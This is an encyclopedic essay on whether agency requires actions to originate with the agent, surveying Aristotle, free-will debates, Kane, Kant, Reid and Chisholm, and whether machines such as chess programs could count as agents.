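# Self-origination as a criterion of agency

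## What it means for an action to start with the agent

An action is self-originated when it starts with the agent rather than merely being passed on by them. Since antiquity, philosophers have used this property to distinguish agents from other objects. A stone rolls because something pushed it, but a person who gets up and crosses the room seems to begin the movement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, philosophers widely agree that agency involves initiating action, but they disagree about what initiating an action requires. Some hold that the action must be uncaused, or that the agent must cause it without being caused to do so. Others require only flexible behaviour under the agent's own control, a condition that some machines might meet.

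The idea rests on an everyday difference between what a person does and what happens to her. Suppose a woman raises her arm to stop a taxi, and later a physiotherapist takes hold of the same arm and lifts it. The arm may move through the same arc both times, but she raises it only when she stops the taxi. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left if we subtract the fact that the arm goes up from the fact that someone raises it.

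The difference between hailing the taxi and what happened in the clinic must involve more than whether the cause lay inside or outside her body. A muscle spasm can also throw an arm upwards with no outside hand involved, and nobody would count the spasm as something she did. An agent also need not intend everything she does. A person who turns on a light may alert a burglar without knowing there is one. On the view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the standard conception of action, alerting the burglar is still something that person does, because it is the same event as an intentional act, or grows out of one.

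In a very broad sense of "agent", anything that has an effect on something else is an agent, as acid is when it dissolves metal. Self-origination is a narrower criterion because it excludes whatever only transmits an effect. It doesn't mention intentions, so it leaves open whether animals and machines qualify.

An agent's actions have causes that can be traced back to things outside the agent. A woman raises her arm because she wants a taxi. She wants one because she is late, and she is late because a train stopped outside the station. Her habit of hailing taxis comes from the city she grew up in, and she has an arm at all because of her parents. If an action starts with an agent only when no cause lies further back, it is hard to find any action that does. But if causes further back make no difference, it is hard to see how she differs from the taxi's brakes, which also have inner workings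 and respond to what came before.

Three claims seem plausible individually but conflict with one another: people's actions start with them, an action that starts with someone has no sufficient cause reaching back beyond that person, and every event has such a cause. Anyone who keeps the first claim has to give up one of the others.

### Aristotle on the staff and the stone

Aristotle gave the criterion its classical form in Book III, chapter 1 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he asks which actions deserve praise and blame. He counts an act as forced when its moving principle (*archē*, a beginning or source) lies outside the person and the person contributes nothing, as when a wind carries someone off. An act is voluntary when its moving principle is in the agent and the agent knows the particular circumstances. A sailor who throws cargo overboard in a storm is a harder case, because he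 doesn't want to lose the cargo and the storm partly explains what he does. Aristotle still places the act closer to the voluntary, because the source that moves the sailor's limbs is in the sailor, and when the source is in someone, it is up to that person whether to act.

Aristotle also anticipated the first step of the puzzle, the claim that pleasant and noble things compel us because they lie outside us and draw us towards them. He answers that every action would then be forced, since people do everything for the sake of such things, and that it is absurd to blame the attractive object rather than oneself for being easily caught by it. He holds that children and animals act voluntarily, although they do not choose, because choice involves deliberation.

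The agent looks less secure as a starting point in Book VIII of Aristotle's *Physics*. In his example, a man moves his hand, the hand moves a staff, and the staff moves a stone. The staff can move the stone only because something else moves the staff. Aristotle argues that such a chain cannot go back forever, because then nothing would start it. It needs a mover that does not depend on another mover as the staff depends on the hand, and in this example that mover is the man.

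So far this agrees with the *Ethics*. But Aristotle's larger aim in Book VIII is to show that motion in the universe never had a beginning, and animals are an awkward case for him because they seem to start moving from rest with nothing pushing them. If an animal can do that, perhaps the whole cosmos once did the same. He replies that animals only seem to start from rest. Something in them is always in motion already, such as growth or breathing, and their surroundings keep those processes going. An animal eats, falls asleep, digests, wakes and walks away. The walk is the animal's own, but food from outside set off the changes that led to its waking. In other cases the surroundings stir thought or appetite, which then moves the whole animal.

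Aristotle argues that nothing can, as a whole, both cause a movement and undergo that same movement, just as no one can teach a lesson and learn it at the same time. So anything that moves itself must have one part that causes the movement and another part that is moved. When a person starts a chain of movements, the chain therefore begins with one part of him moving another.

The two texts are consistent if one is careful about what a starting point has to be. In the *Physics* Aristotle denies that an animal is the first cause of everything that goes into its movement. The *Ethics* requires only that the movement come from the animal and not just through it, as the push comes through the staff. The hand and some facts about wood are enough to explain what the staff did, but explaining what the man did requires mentioning what he wanted and saw. On this interpretation, an origin is a place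 where the kind of explanation changes, though there may well be earlier causes. Readers who find this criterion too weak will say that the man is then only a more complicated staff, and much of the later debate has been about whether they are right.

### Causes, events and determinism

The modern debate relies on some terms that Aristotle did not have, including *determinism*, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix a single future. This is stronger than the claim that every event has causes, because a cause may make its effect likely without guaranteeing it. A worn tyre can cause a crash that might not have happened. An action could therefore have causes even if determinism is false. A criterion of self-origination that requires an action to have no cause is much stricter than one that requires only that its causes left two outcomes possible.

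Philosophers also distinguish two ways an action might come about. In *event causation*, one event brings about another, as when a decision brings about a movement of the arm. In *agent causation*, an agent brings about an event as a persisting thing rather than as a series of events inside it. They disagree about whether "the man moved the staff" is shorthand for a description of events in the man (he wanted the stone gone, he decided to push) or describes a kind of causing that can't be reduced to such events.

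*Compatibilism* is the view that free action can exist if determinism is true, and *incompatibilism* is the view that it cannot. Neither view implies that determinism is true or that it is false. An incompatibilist who is sure that people act freely may conclude that determinism is false, while one who is sure of determinism may conclude that nobody acts freely. Freedom differs from self-origination, since a spider's walk might start with the spider even if nobody would call the spider free. But both raise the disputed question of whether something must have been open until the agent acted.

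Settling whether determinism is true would not by itself settle who is an agent. The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, holds that determinism gives no reason to deny that human beings are agents. She adds that indeterminism does not help, because it only introduces chance, which seems just as problematic for agency. Her point about chance is hard to dispute. If the woman's arm had gone up because of a random event in a nerve, she would have no better claim to have raised it. But an incompatibilist can accept this and still reject Misselhorn's claim about determinism, because indeterminism might be necessary for an action to start with someone without being sufficient for it.

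### Five readings

Most proposals about self-origination fall under one of five readings. The table lists them from the most demanding to the least.

| What has to be true for an action to start with the agent | Strength | Possible if determinism is true? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing causes the action | Strict | No |
| The agent causes the action, and nothing causes the agent to do so | Strict | Not on the usual view |
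| The organism settles something that was open until it acted | Intermediate | No |
| The agent's own states guide the behaviour | Weak | Yes |
| The system behaves flexibly, and nobody operates it from outside | Weak | Yes |

The strict reading rests on the idea that agents can act spontaneously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates this position with Carl Ginet, Timothy O'Connor and E. J. Lowe, among others, and describes it as the view that an agent may initiate an action for no reason and without any prior intention. On this view, reasons may influence the agent strongly, even decisively, but the power to initiate an action is more than being moved by reasons. Some proponents appeal to agent causation, and others to uncaused acts of will. On the second account, when someone raises an arm, an act of will causes the arm to rise, but nothing causes the act of will.

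On the intermediate reading, an action can start with the agent even if it has causes, but what the agent would do must have been open. This means that the influences on the spider or the person had not already fixed what it would do.

The weak reading drops both demands. Its best-known form is the standard theory of action, which Donald Davidson's work made influential. On this theory, an action is an event that the agent's mental states cause in the right way and make sense of from the agent's point of view. In earlier versions the cause is a desire together with a belief, and in later versions it is an intention. In both, for the agent to initiate an action is for the agent's states to cause it, even though those states have causes of their own.

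Critics suspect that this account leaves out the agent. David Velleman argued in 1992 that a person can disown any of the attitudes that cause an action, so those attitudes do not amount to the agent's taking part. He did not want to appeal to agent causation, so he looked for an attitude that nobody can disown and proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Alfred Mele replied that no desire could be the agent, because agents deliberate and decide and desires do neither. For Mele, the agent is the human being who acts, and someone moved by an unwelcome desire still takes part in the action, though defectively. Mele seems right about what Velleman was looking for, but his reply will not satisfy a defender of agent causation, who agrees that the agent is the whole human being and wants to know why only the agent's mental states can cause anything.

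Examples make the differences between the readings easier to see. A wound clock moves its hands for days with nobody touching it. The source of the motion is inside the case, so the clock would be an agent if an inner cause were enough. But it fails even the least demanding reading in the table, because its behaviour is not flexible and it does not adjust its ticking to what happens around it.

A thermostat responds to its surroundings without supervision, turning the heating on when the room cools and off when it warms up. But it has only one response to one kind of change, and somebody else chose the temperature. Whether it counts as responding flexibly depends on how much flexibility one requires, and the word "flexibly" doesn't specify how much.

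A spider crossing a table steps around a crumb, freezes when a shadow passes and sets off again in another direction. The idea that the movement comes from the creature itself seems plausible here, more so than with the thermostat. To satisfy the intermediate reading, the spider would also have to settle which way it goes when everything up to that moment had left the direction open, and observers cannot tell by watching whether it does.

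A chess program pursues an aim that its programmers gave it, but it picks moves that they could not have found. It is clearly flexible, and nobody operates it during the game. It is more contentious whether it has states of its own that guide its play in the sense that matters for agency. If it runs as an ordinary deterministic program, it cannot meet the strict or the intermediate reading.

A person easily meets both forms of the weak reading. The philosophers quoted above disagree about whether any person has ever met the strict one. Each reading has a drawback. If the strict reading is correct and determinism is true, the woman hailing the taxi is no more the origin of what she does than the clock is, and there are no agents at all. If the least demanding reading is correct, agents are common, and the thermostat is a borderline case.

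### Agency as a matter of degree

"Self-origination" translates *Selbstursprünglichkeit*, a word Misselhorn uses in a 2018 article on machine ethics in the German political journal APuZ. She describes the capacity to act along two dimensions, the capacity to be the self-originating source of what one does and the capacity to be guided by reasons. Different kinds of agent have each capacity to different degrees.

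Misselhorn notes that part of the philosophical tradition understood self-origination as agent causation, in which an agent initiates an action without a preceding cause. (This wording conflates an action that has no cause with an action caused by the agent, which the table lists separately.) She considers this demanding and disputed notion optional. On her account, a system has a simple form of self-origination when it interacts with its environment, adapts to some extent to changing conditions, and can start an activity without direct human intervention. These conditions closely resemble those Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed for artificial agents in 2004. Computer-controlled machines can meet them because, although a program specifies how they should behave, they act in individual cases without human intervention.

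In her 2022 essay, Misselhorn calls the two dimensions autonomy and intelligence. She uses "autonomy" to mean operating independently of external intervention, as a robotic vacuum cleaner does when it moves around a house unsupervised, rather than setting oneself ends, as in Kant. A system is more autonomous the more flexibly it behaves, and more autonomous still if it can learn and so change how it operates. Intelligence is how well the system processes information relevant to its goal. The chess program, for example, registers the position, identifies the legal moves and calculates which is most promising.

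Autonomy and intelligence can vary separately. A program that analyses a chess position only when a user enters one may be as intelligent as a program that plays whole games against an opponent, yet it is less autonomous. The vacuum cleaner has a good deal of autonomy but little intelligence. Misselhorn counts the game-playing program as an agent, though not as a moral agent. A *moral agent* is a being that can act rightly or wrongly. According to *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, only an agent can be a moral agent, but the two are distinct.

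The philosopher Janina Loh, in *Roboterethik*, gives a more demanding account of Misselhorn's condition. Loh observes that autonomy can be defined negatively, as the absence of outside compulsion or direct outside control, and that some philosophers think this is enough to ascribe a rudimentary freedom to machines. According to Loh, Misselhorn also requires that inner factors determine the action and that the agent have some control over those factors. Autonomy is then a special form of determination, in which the agent determines the action.

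This is close to the guidance reading, whereas the conditions in APuZ amount to flexible behaviour without an outside operator. The difference matters for the vacuum cleaner. It has the simple form of self-origination because it finds its way around chairs without an operator, but it is much less clear that it controls any of the inner factors that steer it.

On either version, the agent must also act for reasons. On the model that goes back to David Hume, a reason for action is a belief coupled with a favourable attitude such as a desire. For example, someone goes to the library because they want a book and believe the library has it. Some philosophers add an intention, which turns the desire into a plan. Philosophers also disagree about what it takes to have a reason. Some require only that the behaviour can be interpreted in terms of beliefs and desires, while others require inner states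 that correspond to them. Misselhorn thinks artificial systems can satisfy even the second requirement if they have states that function as beliefs, desires and intentions do in humans. Some software is designed to have such states.

A movement can start with a creature that has no reasons at all, and the spider is a plausible example. Davidson held that only beings with language have beliefs and desires, and Kim Sterelny has argued that drives, which need not represent anything, sometimes explain animal behaviour as well as desires do. Even if one of them is right about spiders, a spider's walk is still a better candidate for self-origination than a clock's ticking. An action also starts with the shopper who takes one of two identical tins, though the shopper has a reason only to take a tin and no reason to take that one rather than the other.

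However, self-origination can't be separated from acting for reasons on every reading. On the standard theory, an action starts with the agent because the agent's reasons cause it, so one cannot establish that the action is self-originated before asking whether there were reasons. Misselhorn can treat the two separately because her simple form of self-origination involves no mental states. But self-origination alone then contributes little to agency, and in APuZ she is prepared to call systems agents only if they are capable of self-originated action for reasons. The vacuum cleaner could originate its own actions without acting for reasons.

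Treating self-origination as a matter of degree is incompatible with the strict reading, on which an action starts with the agent only if it has no prior cause. A thermostat, a spider and a person can be placed at different points on a scale because flexibility and independence from an operator come in degrees. But an action either has a prior cause or it doesn't, so a philosopher who holds the strict reading would regard the scale as measuring something other than whether the action started with the agent.

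## Actions that nothing causes

On the most literal form of the strict reading, a free action has no cause at all. Defenders of this view apply it to the act of will, not to the bodily movement that follows, such as an arm rising. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will*, they generally hold that every intentional action is, or begins with, a basic mental action, such as a decision or a volition (an act of willing or trying to move part of one's body).

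Philosophers once assumed that causes always guarantee their effects, so anyone who thought free actions were undetermined had to think them uncaused too. That reason for the view disappeared in the twentieth century, when the idea of probabilistic causes became popular. Carl Ginet, who developed one of the two fullest non-causal theories, has a different reason. In *Can an Indeterministic Cause Leave a Choice Up to the Agent?*, a chapter from 2014, he argues that free actions cannot have causes of any kind. If earlier events cause a choice without guaranteeing it, he thinks, the outcome depends on chance and is not up to the person.

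Others reach the view through theology. Christian philosophers often explain evil as the work of free creatures, and Tamburro (2014), in *The Free Actions of Glorified Saints*, points out that this explanation works only if responsibility for a sin ends with the sinner. If a chain of determining causes ran back through the sinner to the creation of the world, responsibility would end with God. Tamburro defends a non-causal account of free action partly to avoid that result.

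### What makes an uncaused event an action

If a volition has no cause, something else has to distinguish it from events that merely happen in someone's head, such as a tune coming to mind. Ginet distinguishes it by what he calls its "actish" quality, meaning that it seems to the agent as if she is directly making it happen. He stresses the "as if" because he doesn't believe that agents really cause their volitions. On his account, a person acts freely when such an event occurs in her, nothing causes it and she is not under an irresistible compulsion.

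Hugh McCann, who developed the other main non-causal theory, bases it on the nature of deciding. Someone who decides to hail a taxi also means to make that very decision. McCann thinks this intention is part of the decision itself, rather than a second intention before or alongside it. An action such as knocking over a glass, by contrast, can be unintentional. He adds that a decision is spontaneous, and that nothing more basic explains its spontaneity. His theory is less strict than Ginet's because it can allow a free action to have causes, provided that nothing determines it.

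Ginet accepted in 1990 that someone could produce an event with the actish feel by directly stimulating a person's brain, even if that person had no relevant desire or intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that such an event would hardly be an exercise of the person's agency, and that brain stimulation might equally produce an event with McCann's built-in intention.

Ginet can reply that the stimulated volition isn't free, because the electrode causes it. But suppose the same volition occurs in the same person, still with no desire behind it, but without the electrode or any other cause. It now satisfies all of Ginet's conditions. Removing the electrode has removed an outside cause, but it is hard to see how that makes the volition something the person does. McCann could say that the event lacks the spontaneity of a real decision, but his reply would then depend entirely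 on a feature that he says we can't explain in terms of anything else.

This difficulty worries some non-causalists too. Baril (2020), in *A Non-Causal Account of Agential Control*, defends a non-causal theory but concedes that recent ones don't seem to explain what an agent's control over her behaviour consists in. His own proposal, which adapts the work of Harry Frankfurt, explains control by the agent's disposition to endorse what she does, rather than by the absence of a cause. This disposition adds the positive condition that Ginet's account seems to need.

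### Davidson's challenge

People usually act for reasons, and in 1963 Donald Davidson argued that reasons can explain actions only if they cause them. A person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. The reason she acts on differs from a reason she merely has in that she acts *because* she has it, and Davidson saw no better way to understand this "because" than as causal.

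In *Must Indeterminate Rational Actions Be Random?*, Anton (2025) describes Gwen, whose uncle is on life support. She knows that she will inherit a fortune when he dies and that he never wanted machines to keep him alive. She loves him, and she switches off the machine out of respect for his wishes. Both reasons favoured the same act, but it is natural to use causal language and say that his wishes moved her and the inheritance did not.

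Ginet thinks that an intention, rather than a cause, can distinguish a desire that a person acts on from one she merely has. In his example, a woman wants to get her glasses from a room where a friend is sleeping. She would also like to wake him for his company, though she knows he needs sleep. She goes in, expecting to do both. According to Ginet, she acts on her desire for the glasses if she had that desire beforehand and, as she enters, remembers it and intends her entering to help satisfy it. She does not act on her desire for company if she has no such intention about it. In 2016 he repeated that these conditions don't require any causal connection between the desire and the act.

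This reply captures how the woman would answer if asked what she was doing. But suppose that her desire for company causes her to go through the door, while her desire for the glasses has no effect. Causalists such as Alfred Mele deny that she then acts on her desire for the glasses, whatever she intends. It seems possible to be wrong about one's own motives in this way. Ginet could say that a self-deceived person has a second intention that she hides from herself, but he would have to explain what makes it the real one without mentioning what the desire for company caused.

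The reply has other problems. People form intentions for reasons, so Ginet needs to explain those reasons too, and repeating his explanation starts a regress. He also requires the woman to have an intention about her own desire, when she might simply intend to fetch her glasses. McCann avoids this by putting the reason into the decision, so that she decides to enter *for the sake of getting her glasses*. But someone may decide for a dozen reasons, and it is implausible that all twelve are part of what she decides. In *Because She Wanted To*, Randolph Clarke concludes that Ginet's defence of his view does not deal adequately with the main problems.

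Anton suggests that Ginet could call reasons causes in Aristotle's broader sense, which includes the purpose of a thing as well as whatever sets it in motion. A reason could then shape and guide an action without triggering it. But the woman had two possible purposes when she opened the door, and Anton's suggestion doesn't answer Davidson's question of what made one of them the purpose of her act.

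Davidson's challenge doesn't prove that every action has a cause, since someone might find a better account of the "because". Until someone does, it gives us good reason to think that reasons are causes. But it gives us no reason to think that they are *deterministic* causes, so an incompatibilist can accept Davidson's conclusion and still hold that Gwen's love for her uncle didn't determine what she would do.

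### From Hobart's demon to van Inwagen's replays

The oldest complaint about undetermined actions is that they are accidents. Dickinson Miller, writing as R. E. Hobart, gave a classic statement of it in *Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It* (Hobart 1934). He starts from the observation that people who blame themselves call themselves thoughtless or selfish, tracing a bad act to a bad trait. Blaming or praising someone for an act therefore assumes that it came from the person's character. But an act does not come from her character insofar as it is undetermined. In Hobart's words, it "bursts into being from no source". He argues that she is no freer in such an act than if a demon had put the volition in her mind, or if her legs had carried her somewhere she didn't want to go.

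Hobart allowed that human behaviour might contain small undetermined swerves, and held only that they would reduce freedom. His argument is strong when applied to actions with no cause at all, but weaker when applied to actions that a person's character makes likely without guaranteeing them, because he assumes that whatever character does not determine does not come from character. Perhaps cowardice can cause a lie without guaranteeing it, as a worn tyre can cause a crash.

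Peter van Inwagen's version, from 2000, is meant to work even then. Van Inwagen is an incompatibilist who believes in free will, which he describes in *Metaphysics* (2009) as sometimes being able to take more than one of the forks in the road. He imagines Alice deciding whether to lie, with nothing determining her choice. After she tells the truth, God returns the universe to exactly the state it was in shortly before she chose and lets events run forward again, and he repeats this many times. Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* quotes the figures he used: after about a hundred replays Alice has told the truth 53 times and lied 48 times, and after about a thousand she has told the truth 493 times and lied 508 times. Anyone watching would come to think that the outcome of the next replay was a matter of chance.

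Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, sets the argument out in steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. If Alice's choice is undetermined, then over more and more replays the proportion of lies will almost certainly settle towards a fixed value.
2. If it would settle in this way, her lying had a definite probability just before she made her actual choice.
3. If an act has a definite probability just before it occurs, it is not a free act.
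4. So if Alice's choice is undetermined, she does not choose freely.

The replays are only a way of thinking about the original choice. Speaks (2009) explains in *van Inwagen's criticism of agent-causal theories* that whether Alice's first choice was random can't depend on whether God later replays it. Van Inwagen does not accept the conclusion that nobody is free. He thinks the argument must contain a mistake, but he can't find it, so he calls free will a mystery.

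Buchak thinks the first step is unjustified. Van Inwagen expects the proportion to settle because of the law of large numbers, but that law applies only to events that already have a probability, as a coin toss does. If Alice's choice has none, she might lie in the first replay, tell the truth in the next 9, lie in the next 90 and tell the truth in the next 900. Lies would make up a tenth of the first 10 replays, 91 per cent of the first 100 and 9 per cent of the first 1,000, and if the pattern continued, the proportion would never settle. Nothing in the story makes this unlikely. Buchak adds that physics may not assign probabilities to everything agents do, though she leaves that question open.

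Pruss (2022) argues that even a settled proportion would not count against Alice. He holds that if she made the same choice in every replay, that would count against her control, and that a proportion that never settled would be neutral or count against it too. Those are the only other possible results, and the possible results of a test can't all be evidence against the same hypothesis, so a settled proportion must be neutral or evidence in her favour. His argument is weakest on the unvarying choice, since an honest person might tell the truth in every replay even though she was able to lie.

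Buchak's objection seems right and is useful to a non-causalist, who can say that an uncaused volition has no probability because nothing before it makes it more or less likely. But the objection blocks only one argument for the conclusion. A jumble of truths and lies with no pattern would not suggest that Alice was in charge of her choice either.

The conclusion that Alice lacks control depends on the third step. The first two establish at most that her lying had a certain probability, say 0.3, which doesn't by itself show that she lacked control. In 2003, Laura Ekstrom objected to a shorter version of the argument, in which van Inwagen says that undetermined acts are a matter of chance and that nobody acts freely if how she acts is a matter of chance. "Chance" might mean only that an act's probability was below 1. Undetermined acts are a matter of chance in that sense, but nobody has shown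 that this makes them unfree. Or it might mean that something happened without any purpose, which does exclude freedom, but an undetermined lie can have a purpose.

In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, Shabo tries to restore the argument without using the word "chance". In his example, Clara has to decide whether to turn a key and so accept a bet. She doesn't know that scientists have planted a device in her head that works half the time. When it works, it scrambles the signals leading up to her decision and uses a quantum process to make both choices equally likely. When it fails, she decides undisturbed, and both choices happen to be equally likely then too. Shabo assumes that when the device works, Clara's choice is no more up to her than which lamp lights up on a randomising machine. He then asks what makes the choice up to her when the device fails.

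Shabo grants the obvious answer, that without the device Clara decides on the basis of her reasons. But she had reasons both to accept the bet and to decline it, and he says that acting on one set does not show that it was up to her which set prevailed. An incompatibilist could insist that Clara exercises her control in making the choice, so nothing before the choice has to differ. This is coherent, and Shabo admits that his replays don't strictly prove her choice random, but it assumes the power that he asked about. Van Inwagen's argument therefore makes it hard to believe that we control our choices because they are undetermined, though it does not establish that undetermined choices are out of our control.

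### Kane's self-forming actions

Robert Kane tried to show that free choices can have causes without being determined. He recalls on The Information Philosopher that his mentor Wilfrid Sellars challenged him to reconcile incompatibilist free will with modern science. Such free will was usually thought to require uncaused causes, immaterial minds or something equally suspect. Kane answered that most of a person's free choices may well follow from her character, provided that some of the earlier choices that helped form it were undetermined. He calls these earlier choices self-forming actions, and they are the basis of his requirement that people be ultimately responsible for what they do.

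In Kane's best-known example, a businesswoman is hurrying to a meeting that matters for her career when she sees someone being assaulted in an alley. She believes she should stop and get help, but she badly wants to reach the meeting. She makes an effort of will to resist the temptation to walk on. Kane supposes that the strength of this effort is indeterminate, as the position or momentum of a particle can be in quantum physics. Nothing determines whether her effort succeeds, just as nothing may determine whether a particle gets through a barrier.

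Whichever choice she makes, her awareness of the reasons for it causes it without guaranteeing it. Kane also requires that nobody coerces her, and that in choosing she comes to want to act on those reasons more than on any others. Kane can therefore answer Davidson simply by saying that if she stops, she acts on her concern for the victim because that concern caused her to stop.

But she too stops in some replays and walks on in others, and no earlier difference explains why. Kane first replied that an indeterminate effort has no exact strength, so it makes no sense to speak of exactly the same effort occurring twice. Ishtiyaque Haji and Mele answered that the efforts only need to be as alike as indeterminacy permits. This seems right, since the objection doesn't depend on the efforts being exactly alike.

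Kane's more interesting reply is that people can be responsible for an undetermined outcome when they succeed in what they were trying to do. A man swings at a glass tabletop, trying to shatter it, and it is undetermined whether he will. If the glass breaks, he may well be responsible, because he did what he was trying to do. The businesswoman who stops to help has likewise succeeded. But the businesswoman who walks on has failed to do what she was trying to do, and Kane wants her to be responsible too. So in work from 1999 onwards he gave her two simultaneous efforts, one to choose to help and one to choose to go to the meeting, so that one of them succeeds whichever choice she makes.

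Many people have felt torn in this way, but being drawn towards two things is different from trying to choose both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that it makes sense to *try to decide to help*, rather than to try to decide whether to help, and adds that trying to make two obviously incompatible choices at once looks irrational. Clarke and Mele both raised the more serious objection, which concerns the man and the table. He is responsible for the broken glass because he swung at it freely. Likewise, if the businesswoman's choice is free because it results from her effort, her effort must also be free, and Kane needs to explain how.

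He replied that her efforts reflect a character formed by her earlier free choices, and that people generally endorse a choice once they have made it. But endorsement comes too late to give her control over the choice, and the appeal to earlier choices cannot explain the first one. Mele suggests that this matters less than it seems, because people make their earliest free choices as small children, who bear very little responsibility. His example is a boy who decides not to snatch his sister's toy and surely deserves some credit, even though there was a chance that he would take it. Through such choices, people gradually influence how likely they are to act well or badly later. This is a plausible picture of how responsibility grows, but the boy deserves even a little credit only if his decision was a little bit up to him, and pointing out that the credit is small doesn't explain how it was.

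We can test what the indeterminism adds by imagining a second businesswoman in a deterministic world. She has the same conflicting motives, and her concern for the victim causes her to stop. The only difference is that it was bound to. Kane would say that she has less control than the first woman, who has *dual* control and can exercise it in either direction. But the fact that the first woman might have walked on does not by itself show that she has more control. A worn tyre that bursts might not have burst, yet nobody thinks the tyre controls whether it does.

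Both of the first woman's possible choices would have been hers, made for reasons she had and could recognise, and Kane can point to this as a real difference from Hobart's springing legs. Christopher Franklin goes further and argues that these reasons also explain why she made one choice rather than the other, since they raised its probability. That is harder to accept, because her ambition was just as strong in the replays in which she stopped. Anton would object to the demand for further explanation. She thinks a reason can be enough to act on, and can explain the act, without ruling out the alternative. In her view, critics who ask why that reason prevailed are demanding a reason for a reason.

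Anton is right that the woman's concern explains why she stopped. But that explanation doesn't have to mention the indeterminism, and it also explains the second woman's act. Kane has shown how chance could enter a decision without cutting it off from the person's reasons, but not that the chance gives her any more control.

### What a gap in the causes can contribute

Mele has described a more modest theory that makes it easier to see what indeterminism contributes. Suppose the woman at the kerb is deciding whether to take a taxi, and nothing determines whether she remembers that there is also a bus. Everything after that may be deterministic. Her thoughts lead to a judgement about what is best, the judgement causes her decision, and the decision causes her to raise her arm or lower it. Mele points out that people don't control which beliefs like this come to mind even if determinism is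 true, so she loses little or no control if chance settles it.

She does gain what Mele calls ultimate control over her decision, which requires only that no earlier sufficient cause of the decision was made up entirely of things outside her. Whether the bus comes to mind is not up to her, and many incompatibilists would object that a decision that inevitably follows from remembering it is not up to her either. But if the worry about determinism was that events before her birth had already fixed her decision, remembering the bus by chance removes that worry.

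A free action does not have to be entirely uncaused. Incompatibilists usually object to determinism on the grounds that it closes off alternatives or prevents a person from being the ultimate source of what she does. Justin Capes argued in 2017 that an indeterministic cause need not do either. Ginet required free actions to be uncaused because he thought such a cause would leave the choice to chance. But if the same situation were replayed, an uncaused choice would vary just as an indeterministically caused one does, and without causes we lose the most straightforward account of which reason the person acted on.

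A gap in the causes can therefore keep an action from starting somewhere else, since no earlier state of the world settled it, but the gap can't make the action start with the agent. On the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, nothing settles in advance when a radium atom will decay, yet decaying isn't something the atom does in the way that the woman hails a taxi. An incompatibilist has to add something that distinguishes the two, and some have proposed that the agent herself, rather than any event in her, causes the action.

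## The agent as a cause that is not itself caused to act

Defenders of agent causation agree with Hobart that an action with no cause would be an accident. On their version of the strict reading, the person is the cause of the action. When the woman at the kerb hails a taxi, muscles lift her arm, nerves work the muscles, and activity in her brain sets off the nerves. They hold that the woman herself causes an event somewhere in this series, and that nothing causes her to cause it.

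### Kant on beginning a series

Immanuel Kant presented the cases for and against this idea in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), as the third of four "antinomies", pairs of arguments that seem to prove opposite conclusions. The third antinomy is about whether anything can begin a series of events without an earlier event causing it to do so.

One argument concludes that some cause must have started a series of events spontaneously, without being caused to act. Suppose that everything follows from an earlier state by a law of nature. That earlier state must have come about at some point, because if it had always existed, its effect would always have existed too. So it also followed from an earlier state, and so on without a beginning. Kant takes the law of nature to require that every event have a sufficient cause, and he thinks that a series with no beginning never provides one, so the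 supposition must be false.

The opposing argument starts from the state of such a cause just before it acts. If the cause really begins something, nothing in that state can explain what it does next. This break would destroy the connection between events that lets us distinguish experience from dreaming. A cause free from the laws of nature would also have no rule to guide it. An endless series of past causes may be impossible to comprehend, but we also couldn't have worked out that change is possible if we had never experienced it.

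Kant's example of a spontaneous beginning is getting up from a chair. Suppose he gets up and natural causes do not determine that he does. His act follows earlier events but does not arise out of them, and everything that results from it belongs to a new series. Kant calls the act an absolutely first beginning in causality, though not in time. This distinction is useful because it means that someone with parents, habits and a long history could still start a new series of events.

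Kant concedes that his argument for a first beginning concerns only the origin of the world, so it does not show that a person can begin a series of events without being caused to. He claims only that once we accept such a power at the world's origin, we may also attribute it to things within the world. Even a reader who accepts the argument about the origin has little reason to take that further step. Kant's own solution was that natural causation and freedom could both be real. Natural causes determine everything we can experience, while a person as he is in himself, outside time, may still be free. Most later defenders of agent causation have instead wanted an account in which a person begins things at particular times.

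### Reid's active power and Chisholm's unmoved mover

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid explains freedom without appealing to a realm outside time. In *On the Liberty of Moral Agents*, part of his *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788), he defines a moral agent's liberty as power over the determinations of his own will, so that the agent can either will an action or not will it. Reid thinks that every change has a cause, and that a cause in the strict sense is a being that has the power to produce the change and exerts it. A decision is a change, so it has a cause. If the cause is the person who decides, the act is free and he answers for it, but if the cause is some other being, the act belongs to that being.

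Reid did not include desires among the possible causes because he didn't think events cause anything. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Reid*, he held that fire constantly accompanies smoke but does not actively produce it, because only beings with will and understanding have active power. In his view, rational motives influence a person as advice does, or as the parties to a case influence a judge, who can still rule either way. Reid agreed with Aristotle that animals and small children may act voluntarily, but he denied them moral liberty because he thought their strongest passion or appetite always determined what they did.

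Reid's argument that the cause must be either this person or another being is therefore weaker than it looks. Someone who thinks a flood can break a dam will ask why a desire can't cause a decision.

In *Human Freedom and the Self*, Chisholm (1964) accepts that floods break dams and uses the example to support Reid's conclusion. He considers a man who shoots another. If the man's own beliefs and desires caused him to shoot, Chisholm argues, he could no more have held back than the dam could have withstood the flood, even though the cause was inside him. If nothing caused the shot, nobody is responsible for it. So if the man is responsible, at least one event involved in the shooting was caused by the man himself and not by another event.

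Chisholm calls causation by an event *transeunt* and causation by an agent *immanent*, and he uses Aristotle's example of a man moving a stone with a staff to show how they fit together. Transeunt causation covers each step in which events in the man's brain move his muscles, the muscles move his hand, the hand moves the staff, and the staff moves the stone. But the man himself is the immanent cause of one of these events, presumably one in his brain. Chisholm concludes that each of us, when we act, is "a prime mover unmoved", though he acknowledges that some people would reserve this privilege for God.

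Chisholm argues that a man who has never thought about his brain can still cause events in it, odd as this may seem, because people make many things happen without knowing it. A man who picks up a staff, for example, also stirs the air and shifts a shadow on the grass. He can cause the brain event just as unwittingly, although that event helps to cause the staff's movement, while the stirring of the air is an effect of it.

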